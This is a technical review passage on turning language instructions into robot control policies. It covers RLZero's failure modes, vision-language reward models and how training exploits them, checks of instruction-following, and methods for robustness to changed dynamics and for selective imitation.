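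GPT-4o sometimes chose the method with the lower return. For Stickman's lunges, the base policy averaged a higher return than RLZero (250 to 191), but GPT-4o chose RLZero in all five runs. SMODICE had the higher return on three Stickman clips. GPT-4o mostly chose SMODICE on two of them, but on the third, the yoga pose Warrior III, it chose RLZero in three of five runs. On the 3D humanoid, RLZero's return was between 199.8 and 200 for every clip, from running to a cat's handstand. The return had probably reached a ceiling there, so it cannot show which movements RLZero copied well.

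### Failures in the video, the search and the policy

Because RLZero produces images at two points, a user can often tell where a failure began. The first component to check is the generator, which has 43 million parameters. It failed to produce a usable video when asked for a kick from Walker, a bunny hop from Quadruped, a front roll from Cheetah or raised hands from Stickman. None of these combinations was among the 25 tested.

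The wording of an instruction also matters. Mazzaglia and colleagues had tuned GenRL's prompts for InternVideo2, which was biased toward human actions. They used "spider running fast" to make Quadruped run and "praying" to make Stickman sit on its knees. InternVideo2 also had trouble distinguishing forward flips from backward ones, so they counted flips in either direction as correct.

Sikchi and colleagues expect larger video models to solve this. That may be true for simple simulated bodies, but a larger version of GenRL's generator added detail to Minecraft scenes without making them precise. A general-purpose video model would produce clearer images, but they would often show a different body and background, which makes the search harder.

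The search can fail too, because SigLIP sometimes matches features of the background instead of the body. It also confuses body parts that look alike, such as Walker's head and legs, which differ only slightly in width. The best match can then be a pose with the head and legs swapped, and the agent imitates that wrong pose even though the generated video was correct.

If both the video and the retrieved frames look right, the fault probably lies in the task vector or the pretrained policies. RLZero won only two of five runs each on making Quadruped lie still and making Cheetah lie down, although both tasks seem easier than a backflip. Mazzaglia and colleagues noticed that GenRL's targets for static tasks were often slightly in motion. RLZero's similar generator may have the same flaw, and retrieving velocities would pass it on to the policy.

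Some behavior may be missing from the data altogether. When Mazzaglia and colleagues asked GenRL to open an unfamiliar kitchen cabinet, its arm sometimes reached for the door but didn't open it, probably because no recording showed the door opening. RLZero also depends on recordings, so even a convincing video of an open cabinet wouldn't help if the recordings contained no such state for the search to retrieve.

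### Successors that keep the order of events

*Plan, Don't Pose* (Shvetsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) replaces RLZero's single task vector with a sequence. Its method, Text2BFM, also uses a frozen behavioral foundation model but needs no generated video. For each recorded human motion, it calculates task vectors from a moving window of upcoming states, as BFM-Zero does for tracking. An instruction such as "walk forward, then turn left" can therefore have different vectors at different times.

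One network learns to compress each sequence by a factor of eight and reconstruct it. Extra training objectives keep the compressed version close to the motion's written description. A second network learns to generate compressed sequences from text. The system then expands these into task vectors for the pretrained policy to follow. Training these networks took about 45 hours on one GPU, not counting the policy's pretraining.

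Text2BFM needs motions that people have described, a requirement RLZero was designed to avoid. Its larger dataset, HumanML3D, has 14,616 motions and 44,970 descriptions. On this dataset, an evaluation model ranked the correct description among its top three for 87.6% of Text2BFM's motions, versus 80.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison. However, the overall distribution of Text2BFM's motions was less like real human movement. Its policy had also learned from additional motion data, so the comparison was unequal.

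Shvetsov and colleagues also tested averaging the whole sequence into one vector, as RLZero does. This put the correct description in the top three 78.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the full method in the same test. Using the uncompressed sequence gave only 74.3%, though it did better than averaging on the other two measures. Averaging therefore loses useful information, but a long sequence is hard to generate from text.

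Long instructions are difficult even for Text2BFM, which keeps the order of actions. When an instruction contained three actions, Text2BFM performed them in the right order 39.5% of the time. Splitting the instruction into clauses and generating a sequence for each clause raised this to 67.1%. With four actions, the rate with splitting was 50.9%. RLZero could also split instructions and run one task vector after another, but it would need a rule for when to switch.

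Shvetsov and colleagues criticize RLZero's dependence on heavy image and video generation, but they do not include RLZero in their comparisons. All of the RLZero results above come from simulations run by the team that built it. BFM-Zero, from Li and colleagues, runs on a real robot but does not take sentences as input.

Other language systems for humanoids also avoid RLZero's image search. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) presents RoboGhost, which passes a text-to-motion model's internal representation directly to the robot's policy. This avoids generating a full human motion and then adapting it to the robot's body, which is slow and can introduce errors. *OMG* (2026) instead generates a motion for the robot to follow, and accepts audio or a recorded human movement as well as text.

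## Other ways to get from an instruction to a policy

Instead of using RLZero, a developer could reward the agent for looking like what the sentence describes, train it on demonstrations people have described, generate a policy's weights from the text, or have a language model write the controller as a program. These options differ in the supervision they need beforehand and the work each new instruction takes.

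### Scoring images against a sentence

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) computes rewards with CLIP, a pretrained model that turns both images and sentences into embeddings. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current image and the instruction. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on this reward.

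Much of an image, such as the background, has nothing to do with the task. The builder can therefore add a neutral sentence, such as "a humanoid robot" for the task "a humanoid robot kneeling". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the task, the neutral sentence and the image, all scaled to length 1. The reward becomes

$$r = 1 - \tfrac12\,\big\|\,\alpha\,p + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\,\big\|^2,$$

where p is the point closest to s on the line through b and g. At α = 0 this is the plain similarity. At α = 1 it ignores every difference between images except the one that separates the two sentences. Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

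With the largest public CLIP model, a simulated humanoid reached 100% success at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It reached 64% at putting its hands on its hips, and 0% at standing on one leg and at crossing its arms. One of the researchers judged the runs, counting a run as a success if the humanoid did the task for at least half of the steps. In another task, where a car has to climb a hill, training failed with the standard graphics and succeeded once the researchers added realistic textures.

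A single image does not show the direction of a movement. RoboCLIP uses a pretrained video-and-language model instead. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among earlier visual rewards.

A new sentence changes the reward, and a policy trained only to kneel has no input for requesting the splits, so each sentence needs its own training run. Developers can avoid this by giving the policy the sentence as an input and training on many sentences at once. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes a single agent trained with CLIP rewards on thousands of language goals. This approach moves the training to the start, and the agent can only be expected to handle sentences similar to those it was trained on.

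### How training exploits the score

Newer systems often ask a vision-language model directly whether the robot has succeeded. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent was trained this way to assemble a nut. Its predicted reward kept rising, but it never completed the task, because the model repeatedly predicted success too early. Training on robot data does not remove such errors. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave the maximum score to a robot that should have put a toy on a towel but was still holding it in the air above. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

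*VLAW* (2026) counts a run as successful only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This stricter threshold substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labeled runs, but it does not address the problem reported in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), where paraphrasing the instruction can change the score of the same recording.

Luo and colleagues found a failure that is harder to notice because the success rate rises at the same time. They fine-tuned a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. The share of runs in which the arm failed and opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When they rewarded actual completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only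 1.6.

Most failed runs make little progress, so Robometer gives them low scores, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores much higher. If training penalizes departures from the initial policy, the best policy multiplies the original share of each outcome by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to total 1, where r is the outcome's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose successes, wrong-drawer failures and other failures start at 17%, 14% and 69%, and have rewards of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the shares become 31%, 23% and 46%. Wrong-drawer failures increase even though they score less than successes, because they replace failures that score far lower.

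The usual accuracy test did not reveal this problem because wrong-drawer runs made up only about a sixth of all failures. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The problem also appeared on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training with Robometer, and to 10.0% after training on actual completion.

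Builders can check for this before training by scoring runs of the initial policy. If wrong-object runs score above the runs they could replace, training will probably make them more common. This prediction held in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies. Their remedy is to redraw each run with every object the instruction does not name in its starting position, then score the new images. In the drawer task, this kept the gain in success (14.1 points) and almost removed the rise in wrong-drawer failures (1.9 points). But it requires a simulator that can redraw the scene.

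### Learning from demonstrations with descriptions

If people describe what each demonstration shows, a policy can take the description as an input and learn by behavior cloning. The descriptions need not cover all the data. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2021), people operated a simulated robot arm without assigned tasks. A program cut the recordings into short pieces and used the last image of each piece as its goal. People wrote instructions for less than 1% of the data.

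Two encoders turned goal images and sentences into the same kind of goal vector, and a single policy learned to act on that vector. The arm could therefore learn most of its control from pieces without a description. Across 18 kinds of task, it succeeded 68.6% of the time when given a sentence, about as often as a similar policy given a goal image (66.4%). Adding a pretrained language model raised the success rate with sentences to 74.1%.

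*Vision-language-action models* apply the idea on a larger scale, usually starting from a network pretrained on images and text. π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, combines such a network with a second one that generates chunks of continuous actions. Nvidia's GR00T is divided similarly. *World-action models* also learn to predict future images. These models need no further training for instructions that resemble their training data, but they may need new demonstrations for unfamiliar tasks. Cloning also leaves them open to covariate shift.

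For humanoids in simulation, the demonstrations can come from motion capture of people, paired with descriptions of the movements. Motion capture records poses but not the joint commands that would produce them, so Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPT*, first had to recover the actions. They trained policies to track the movements in a physics simulator, discarded runs in which the body fell or strayed too far from the recorded movement, and kept about 1,200 hours of the simulated motion. They then trained SCRIPT to generate actions from the description and the body's recent states.

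After cloning, SCRIPT trains the policy further in the simulator with two rewards, one for staying close to the reference movement and one for matching the given text better than other descriptions. The text reward is again a similarity score, but the reference reward limits how much the policy can exploit it. Without the text reward, the policy moved cautiously to stay upright and followed the instructions less well.

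On HumanML3D, an evaluation model ranked the correct description in its top three for 69.3% of SCRIPT's movements, compared with 64.1% for the best earlier method tested and 88.2% for the simulated reference movements. Cloning alone reached 68.9%, so the practice hardly changed how well SCRIPT followed text, but it made the movements more realistic and slightly steadier. After a push of 800 newtons, the humanoid fell within two seconds in 25.2% of runs, down from 27.4%.

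### Generating the weights or the program

A large model can be too slow for a robot's control loop. *TeNet* (Bighashdel and Luck, 2026) runs a large language model only once per instruction, to convert the text into an embedding. A *hypernetwork* (a network that outputs the weights of another network) then turns the embedding into a policy with about 40,000 weights. The policy never receives the text and can output more than 9,000 actions per second.

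TeNet is trained on expert demonstrations and descriptions of many tasks. Its hypernetwork learns to output weights for a policy that reproduces the expert's actions, and an optional loss brings each description's embedding close to those of matching demonstrations. TeNet succeeded 98% of the time on 50 simulated manipulation tasks. Prompt-DT, which needs a short demonstration of each task at test time, reached 61%, but a version with its own hypernetwork reached 97%. Most of TeNet's advantage therefore came from generating separate weights for each task. Its use of language removed the need for a demonstration at test time.

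TeNet needs much more data to handle new tasks. Its success rate on unfamiliar versions of a pick-and-place task was 80% when the dataset had 50 versions of the task and 99% when it had 1,600. Complicated paraphrases of the instructions lowered success on a set of ten tasks from 99% to 89%. TeNet's policies also read positions directly from the simulator instead of using a camera.

Choi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *HuGo*, have GPT-5.4 write the controller as a program. At every step, the program reads the positions of the robot and the relevant objects, then outputs a walking command, two hand positions and a body height. An existing whole-body policy turns these into joint movements. The program improves through trial and error:

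1. Run it from 100 starting states and choose a failed run.
2. Have the language model examine measurements and video frames from that run and diagnose the fault.
3. Have it propose a small change to the code, and keep the change only if the success rate rises.
4. Repeat, then do the whole process ten times and keep the best program.

With one whole-body policy, the resulting programs succeeded between 76% and 100% of the time on five tasks, such as pressing a button and lifting a box. Reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards never succeeded more than 12% of the time. Each task took a few hours and cost about $11. With another whole-body policy, the programs lifted the box only 25% of the time, because the arms knocked it away and the language model did not identify the cause. A short hint about the geometry raised this to 72%.

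HuGo still needs someone to write a test for success, although Choi and colleagues describe it as free of reward design. On the real robot, a motion-capture system supplied the positions. One button-pressing program fell from 90% success in simulation to 20% on the robot, and three rounds of improvement using real trials brought it back to 90%.

| Method | Supervision and equipment needed beforehand | Cost of a new instruction |
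|---|---|---|
| CLIP rewards | A pretrained image-and-text model and a simulator | A reinforcement learning run |
| Vision-language-action models | Robot demonstrations with instructions | None if the training data cover it, otherwise new demonstrations |
| SCRIPT | Described human movements and a simulator | None if the training data cover it |
| TeNet | Expert demonstrations with descriptions | One pass through the text model and hypernetwork |
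| HuGo | A whole-body policy, object positions and a success test | About $11 and a few hours |
| RLZero | Unlabeled experience and a video generator, plus hand-written rewards for some bodies | About 25 seconds |

### Whether the agent follows the words or the scene

A robot that picks up the ketchup when told to may have understood the instruction, or it may have learned to pick up the ketchup whenever it sees that table. Success rates cannot show which when each training scene comes with only one task. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested this with two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA.

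The test used ten scenes from LIBERO-Object, a simulated benchmark, each with six objects. The scene and the robot's starting position stayed the same, and only the object's name in the instruction changed, for example from "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". Every named object was visible, within reach and represented in the training data. The test was repeated with π0.5 and GR00T in six real scenes.

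| Setting | Policy | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object | Completed the new task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
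| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

An agent choosing at random among the six objects would go for the newly named one about 17% of the time, more often than any of these policies did. With the original instructions, all four policies succeeded at least 98% of the time on the same benchmark.

Language still affected the policies. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success on the original LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. Replacing only the object names with random nouns lowered it to 96.6%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks differ in their goals, an unrelated sentence cut every policy's success to 12% or less. So a sentence can disrupt a policy's behavior even if the object it names does not determine where the arm goes.

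Jiang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of the instruction in π0.5 and GR00T, and these identified the newly named object almost perfectly. This is a modest result, because the representations are of text that contains the name. It shows that the networks keep the name during processing, but they may still fail to connect it with the right object in the image.

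Other measurements suggest that the instruction has a weak influence on the action. An attention-based measure put the instruction's share of the input to π0.5's action network at 26% to 28% on LIBERO and 10% on the real robot. Most of the rest came from images and the robot's state. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the network's attention stayed on the tomato sauce. Fine-tuning also made the instruction's representation vary more with the scene and less with the named object. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that any of this causes the failure. The tested policies had all been fine-tuned on the benchmark, so the results may not apply to models trained on scenes with several possible tasks.

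### A check with changed instructions

Anyone who can run an agent can do a small version of this test:

1. Set up a scene with at least two objects that the agent has handled successfully elsewhere.
2. Run the usual instruction several times from the same starting position.
3. Change only the object's name and run it again, the same number of times.
4. Record which object the agent goes for first, whether or not it completes the task.
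5. Count how often the choice changes to the newly named object.

Recording which object the agent chooses separately from whether it succeeds keeps a failed grasp from being counted as a failure to follow the instruction. If the agent follows the new name in all of 20 independent runs, we can say with 95% confidence that it does so more than about 86% of the time. Repeating the test with a nonsense sentence is also useful, because an agent that still carries out the usual task must be inferring that task from the scene.

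Bighashdel and Luck ran a similar test on TeNet, without objects. They gave the same simulated runner different target speeds, including five it had not trained on, and its speed closely matched the instruction. It leveled off at about 3 meters per second when told to run at 3.5, near the body's physical limit. In SCRIPT, the body's recent movement competes with the instruction for influence over the policy. Giving the policy a longer history of movement lowered the top-three score from 68.9% to 65.4%, so a suitable test would start from the same movement each time and change only the sentence.

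A reward model needs the reverse test, which keeps the recording fixed and changes the instruction. If a video of the upper drawer opening scores almost as well for "open the middle drawer" as for "open the upper drawer", training on that score will do little to teach a policy which drawer to open.

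## Testing the agents when the environment changes

On the icy road, even a perfect copy of the demonstrator has a 1% risk of sliding into the ditch at each step. Retraining the car on the ice may not help either, because there may be no policy that can reproduce the demonstrator's occupancy there.

Suppose driving at the recorded speed always carries the 1% risk, driving slowly carries none, and the state includes speed. A car that keeps the recorded speed spends half its discounted time in the ditch, so its total variation distance from the demonstrator is about 0.50. A car that slows down is almost never in a recorded state, so its distance is close to 1. Distribution matching therefore selects the faster car. Leaving speed out of the comparison would reverse the choice, but the designer would have to know in advance which parts of the state a good driver changes on ice.

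### How far the occupancy can move

The first section gave a bound from Agrawal and colleagues on how far a change in dynamics can move a fixed policy's occupancy. It follows from the Bellman flow constraint. Let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the policy's state occupancies under the old and new dynamics, and let P₀ and P₁ turn a distribution of current states into the distribution of next states. Subtracting one flow constraint from the other removes the starting states and leaves

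$$\rho_1-\rho_0 = \gamma P_1(\rho_1-\rho_0) + \gamma(P_1-P_0)\rho_0.$$

Let Δ be the total variation distance between ρ₀ and ρ₁. One step under the same dynamics cannot make two distributions more different, so the first term contributes at most γΔ. If the new dynamics change the next-state probabilities by at most ε′, the second term contributes at most γε′. Therefore

$$\Delta \le \gamma\Delta+\gamma\varepsilon', \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon'}{1-\gamma}.$$

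On the icy road, the bound of 0.99 was about twice the actual shift. The bound is closer for smaller changes. With a slip probability of 0.1%, the bound is 0.099 and the actual shift is 0.090. But the bound doesn't account for recovery. If the car has a 50% chance of climbing out at each step, a 1% slip probability shifts the occupancy by only 0.019, while the bound is still 0.99.

The bound is also of little use for most physical changes, because total variation measures how often the next state differs, not by how much. In a deterministic simulator, if a heavier leg lands a millimeter from its old position, ε′ = 1. The bound is then 99, although the distance it limits cannot exceed 1. Developers therefore have to measure how well an agent performs under a particular change.

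### A test for brittleness

A simple test changes one property of the environment at a time:

1. Choose a property, such as friction, and keep everything else fixed.
2. Increase the change in steps, from none to the point where the task is barely possible.
3. Run the agent many times at each step without retraining it, and repeat with agents trained from several random seeds.
4. Plot average return against the size of the change.
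5. If possible, add the return of a policy trained in each changed environment.

The last curve shows how much harder the task has become. If it falls along with the agent's curve, the change has probably made the task harder for any policy, but if only the agent's curve falls, the agent is brittle.

| Property | Example of a range to test |
|---|---|
| Friction | A constant resistance of 0 to 30 newton-meters at each of Walker's joints |
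| Actuation | Cheetah's motors at 100% down to 70% of their usual strength |
| Load | Walker's body mass from its usual value to double |
| Sensor noise | Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.2, or 5% to 20% of readings missing |
| Starting state | Positions from which the demonstrator never started |

The first three ranges come from Agrawal and colleagues, who ran 100 episodes for each of five seeds at every setting. They stopped at a 30% loss of motor strength because Cheetah could hardly move at 40%, so a comparison there would have shown nothing about the methods. The noise levels come from *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*.

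Sensor noise and new starting states do not change the dynamics, so they need separate plots. A policy that fails only from new starting states may need more varied demonstrations, while one that fails only when friction changes needs a different remedy.

### Training one task for the worst case

If nobody can collect data in the new environment, developers can train the policy against a range of possible changes. DRBC (Distributionally Robust Behavior Cloning), a method from 2023, does this for one task at a time. So does BE-DROIL, which Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025) present in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*. Both use only demonstrations from the original environment and look for the policy that solves

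$$\min_\pi\,\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E^T}\big[L(\pi(s),\pi_E(s))\big].$$

Here 𝒯 is the set of dynamics within ε′ of the original, ρ_E^T is the occupancy the demonstrator's policy would have under dynamics T, and L is the error in copying the demonstrator's action. The policy should therefore copy the demonstrator well in the states the demonstrator might reach under any of these dynamics.

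The recordings contain no data from other dynamics, so the methods use a bound like the one above to replace the set of dynamics with a set of occupancies. They then reweight the recorded samples. DRBC allows any occupancy close enough to the original. BE-DROIL also requires the occupancy to satisfy the Bellman flow constraint, which makes the worst case less pessimistic by ruling out many distributions that the demonstrator could not produce under any dynamics.

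Both methods can only reweight recorded states, so the car still cannot learn from dry-road recordings how to leave the ditch. Both also treat the demonstrator's old action as correct under the new dynamics, so the car would not learn to slow down on ice.

In the BE-DROIL paper, Agrawal and colleagues changed gravity, stiffness, damping, friction and actuator range on four simulated bodies. As the changes grew, ordinary cloning failed quickly and DRBC declined more slowly. BE-DROIL lost the least return on Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, and stayed nearly constant on Ant. On HalfCheetah it did best when stiffness changed, but its return fell more steeply under extra damping and friction.

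The researchers tuned DRBC separately for each body, but they tuned BE-DROIL only on Ant and reused those settings for the other bodies. They report that small adjustments to the learning rate and the assumed size of the change closed most of the gap on HalfCheetah. Someone preparing an agent for an unknown environment would have no returns from that environment to guide such adjustments.

### Making only the task vector robust

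Standard behavioral foundation models have the same weakness, because they assume that the dynamics never change. RBFM, which Agrawal and colleagues proposed in May 2026, keeps all the pretrained networks fixed and makes only the choice of task vector z robust. The baseline, FB-IL, chooses z by cloning the demonstrated actions, without considering other dynamics.

*RBFM-Light* uses the same kind of worst case as DRBC. Let ℓ_z(s) be the copying error of π_z in recorded state s. RBFM-Light minimizes

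$$\min_{z,\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[(\ell_z(s)-\lambda)_+\big]+\varepsilon\big(\max_s \ell_z(s)-\lambda\big)_+ +\lambda,$$

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Minimizing over the single number λ gives the average error after moving a share ε of the weight from the states with the smallest errors to the state with the largest. Suppose 90% of the recorded driving is on straight road and 10% is in bends:

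| Task vector | Error on straights | Error in bends | Ordinary average | Worst case with ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.140 | 0.460 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.195 |

FB-IL chooses A, and RBFM-Light chooses B. B copies the demonstrator slightly less well than A when the environment stays the same, but much better if the new dynamics put the car in difficult bends more often.

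*RBFM-Heavy* adds the Bellman flow constraint, as BE-DROIL does. The worst case can then put more weight on bends only if it also puts more weight on recorded transitions that lead into them. The constraint requires a second network, which estimates how much weighted copying error lies ahead. Training alternates between updating that network and updating z. The network is small because its inputs are the pretrained model's forward features.

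The experiments covered 12 tasks, four each on Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah. Each method received four demonstrations from the original environment, which changed only during testing. Besides the changes in the earlier table, Walker faced stronger gravity, and Cheetah had stiffer or more restricted joints. Quadruped faced a sideways pull of up to 7.5 m/s², softer ground, and motor commands limited to as little as 30% of their usual range.

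In most settings, RBFM-Heavy had the highest return under large changes, RBFM-Light came second, and FB-IL's return fell fastest. The difference was clearest on Cheetah, where FB-IL's return dropped almost to zero at moderate joint friction while RBFM-Heavy still moved well. When Quadruped's motor commands became too limited, every method failed.

Agrawal and colleagues compared RBFM with DRBC and BE-DROIL only on Walker, as they increased its body mass. The times in the table are averages across environments and tasks.

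| Method | Time per task | Return as Walker becomes heavier |
|---|---|---|
| DRBC | 5 hours 23 minutes | Far below the pretrained methods at small and moderate changes |
| BE-DROIL | 6 hours 10 minutes | Also far below them at first, but level with FB-IL or slightly above it at large changes |
| FB-IL | 1 minute | High at first, but falls faster than RBFM |
| RBFM-Light | 5 minutes | Above FB-IL and both single-task methods |
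| RBFM-Heavy | 10 minutes | Above FB-IL and both single-task methods |

Pretraining therefore gave FB-IL a better starting point but did not make it robust. Pretraining also took about 14 hours on the same GPU, not counting data collection, so RBFM-Heavy uses less computing time than either single-task method from the third task onward.

These results depend on having enough pretraining data. With 100,000 transitions on Walker's flip task, no method was consistently best. RBFM led consistently once there were a million transitions, and on Walker it also led with data from two other exploration programs.

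The demonstrations came from a pretrained behavioral foundation model, which probably favored FB-IL and RBFM over methods that train a new policy. If FB-IL and RBFM searched that same model, an ideal answer for both was the demonstrator's own task vector, which has no copying error in any recorded state. RBFM's advantage over FB-IL would then come from a better search. The experiments don't show how large that advantage would be with human demonstrators.

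The theory does not cover the tests. At a discount of 0.99, ε = 0.8 corresponds to a change of only about 0.8% in the next-state probabilities at each step, but changing the mass or friction in these deterministic simulators usually counts as a 100% change.

The choice of ε determines how much return the agent gives up when the environment stays the same. On Quadruped's jumping task, a small ε gave RBFM-Heavy its highest return on normal ground, but that return fell sharply as the ground softened. A larger ε modestly reduced the return on normal ground and slowed the decline. Agrawal and colleagues chose 0.8 for all their experiments because it gave the best compromise in this test. A smaller value suits a developer who expects little change.

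### Pretraining on several kinds of dynamics

Pretraining the standard model on data from many environments does not solve this problem, because the model averages over them. Suppose a robot stands between two doors and cannot see which one is open. In half of the recorded layouts only the left door opens, and in the other half only the right one does. Averaged over all the layouts, each direction leads through a door 50% of the time, so the model does not favor the correct direction in any particular layout.

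In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) found that an FB model trained on mixed layouts chose poor policies even for layouts in its training data. They call this problem *interference*. Adding environments can therefore lower performance in the original one unless the model can tell them apart.

Their first remedy, *Belief-FB*, gives the model information about the current dynamics:

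1. Pretrain a transformer to summarize a set of transitions from one environment as a vector h, from which another network can predict next states.
2. Pretrain the FB model with h as an extra input to the forward function F. The backward function B stays the same for all environments.
3. In a new environment, run an exploration policy briefly and calculate h from the resulting transitions.
4. Use that h with the task vector to choose actions, without further training.

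With h, the robot can learn different predictions for the two layouts. During pretraining, *Rotation-FB* also samples task vectors from directions near h instead of uniformly, so different dynamics use different regions of the task-vector space and interfere less.

Bobrin and colleagues tested both methods in a grid of rooms with changing layouts, a point-mass maze, and a four-legged body in different winds. The first two had 30 versions for training and 20 new ones for testing, and the third had 16 and 4. The new methods earned up to twice the return of the baselines, but they need varied data in advance and a short trial in the new environment, so the car would have to drive on an icy road before it could detect how slippery the road was.

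An FB model can sometimes cope with changed dynamics without such a summary. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) trained agents on bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping. At the usual values, which lie between the two, ordinary FB did as well in two of three environments as an *oracle* trained with full information. At twice the usual values, it did worse than the oracle in all three.

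This differs from Bobrin and colleagues' result with doors, probably because similar actions work when mass changes moderately, whereas the agent needs the opposite action when a different door is open. Averaging can therefore work for changes in mass but is useless for the doors. Harsher dynamics can also make the collected data less varied. Jeen and colleagues think this happened when they doubled mass and damping, because the exploration policy struggled to reach many states.

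In tests with noisy and missing sensor readings, ordinary FB scored less than half as much as the oracle in five of six cases. Adding recent observations to the input raised scores somewhat on Walker and Quadruped but lowered them on Cheetah. In the tests with changed mass and damping, adding them lowered scores in five of six cases.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* attributes the noise problem to two kinds of error. When their inputs are noisy, B misidentifies the task, and F and the policy misidentify the state. The thesis proposes *FB-M*, which gives all three a memory network that summarizes recent observations and actions. As with Belief-FB, the memory can help the agent recognize different dynamics only if the pretraining data includes them.

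An agent can also keep training while it is in use. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) presents RAIL, which updates its policy only when it detects unfamiliar experience, because constant retraining can make the policy generalize less well. It uses a discriminator to choose which of the agent's own actions to copy. Yoon and Seo designed RAIL for covariate shift and tested it with injected noise, so their results are not evidence that it can handle a new friction coefficient.

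### Letting the agent stop

*Selective imitation* allows the agent to stop when its demonstrations no longer determine what to do. Goel and colleagues (May 2026) use demonstrations with actions from the training environment and recordings of the same demonstrator in the new one, which need to show only states. Dashcam videos from another city are an example. For a deterministic demonstrator, their algorithm, *SeqRejectron*, works as follows:

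1. Find all the candidate policies that agree with every demonstrated action in the training environment.
2. Choose one of them to control the agent.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small group of *validators* from the other candidates.
4. Let the agent act while every validator agrees with its next action, and stop it at the first disagreement.

A small group of validators is enough, by symmetry. If the demonstrator's policy and K validators are random draws from the same pool, the chance that the demonstrator's policy is the first to disagree with the agent is at most 1/(K+1). With nine validators, that is 10%. Goel and colleagues extend the argument to a demonstrator whose policy is not a random draw.

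The agent is guaranteed to stop only rarely in the training environment. In the new environment, its expected cost before it stops is guaranteed to be close to the demonstrator's over the same steps. For a tolerance of ε on both guarantees, the number of recordings needed from each environment grows roughly as log|Π|/ε², where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, so halving the tolerance requires about four times as many recordings. If the demonstrators sometimes act at random, the number of demonstrations with actions must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, so halving the tolerance requires at least eight times as many.

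The guarantee holds however much the dynamics change, but an agent that stops immediately in every new environment would satisfy it. It is also relative to the demonstrator's behavior, so it doesn't ensure safety. On the icy road, candidates trained on dry-road recordings all agree while the car is on the road, so the car may keep driving until it slides into the ditch, and stop there because the candidates disagree about what to do next. This satisfies the guarantee because a demonstrator with the same policy would have slid as often.

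Stopping is also unsafe for some machines, such as a walking robot or an aircraft, which need somebody to take over. Goel and colleagues give a second guarantee for that case, based on the cost of the whole run, including the part after the demonstrator takes control. An agent that stopped only when it was too late to recover would do badly by this measure.

A test on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, used demonstrations recorded without wind and added a steady wind in the new environment. Each of the 20 trials used 30 recordings from each environment and three validators. With a suitable threshold, the agent almost never handed over control without wind, and handed over much more often in the wind. Handing over improved performance, though partly because the demonstrator, a controller tuned to land in that wind, flew the rest of the way. The test also chose validators by a simpler method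 than the proven algorithm, which does not yet have an efficient version for demonstrators who act at random.
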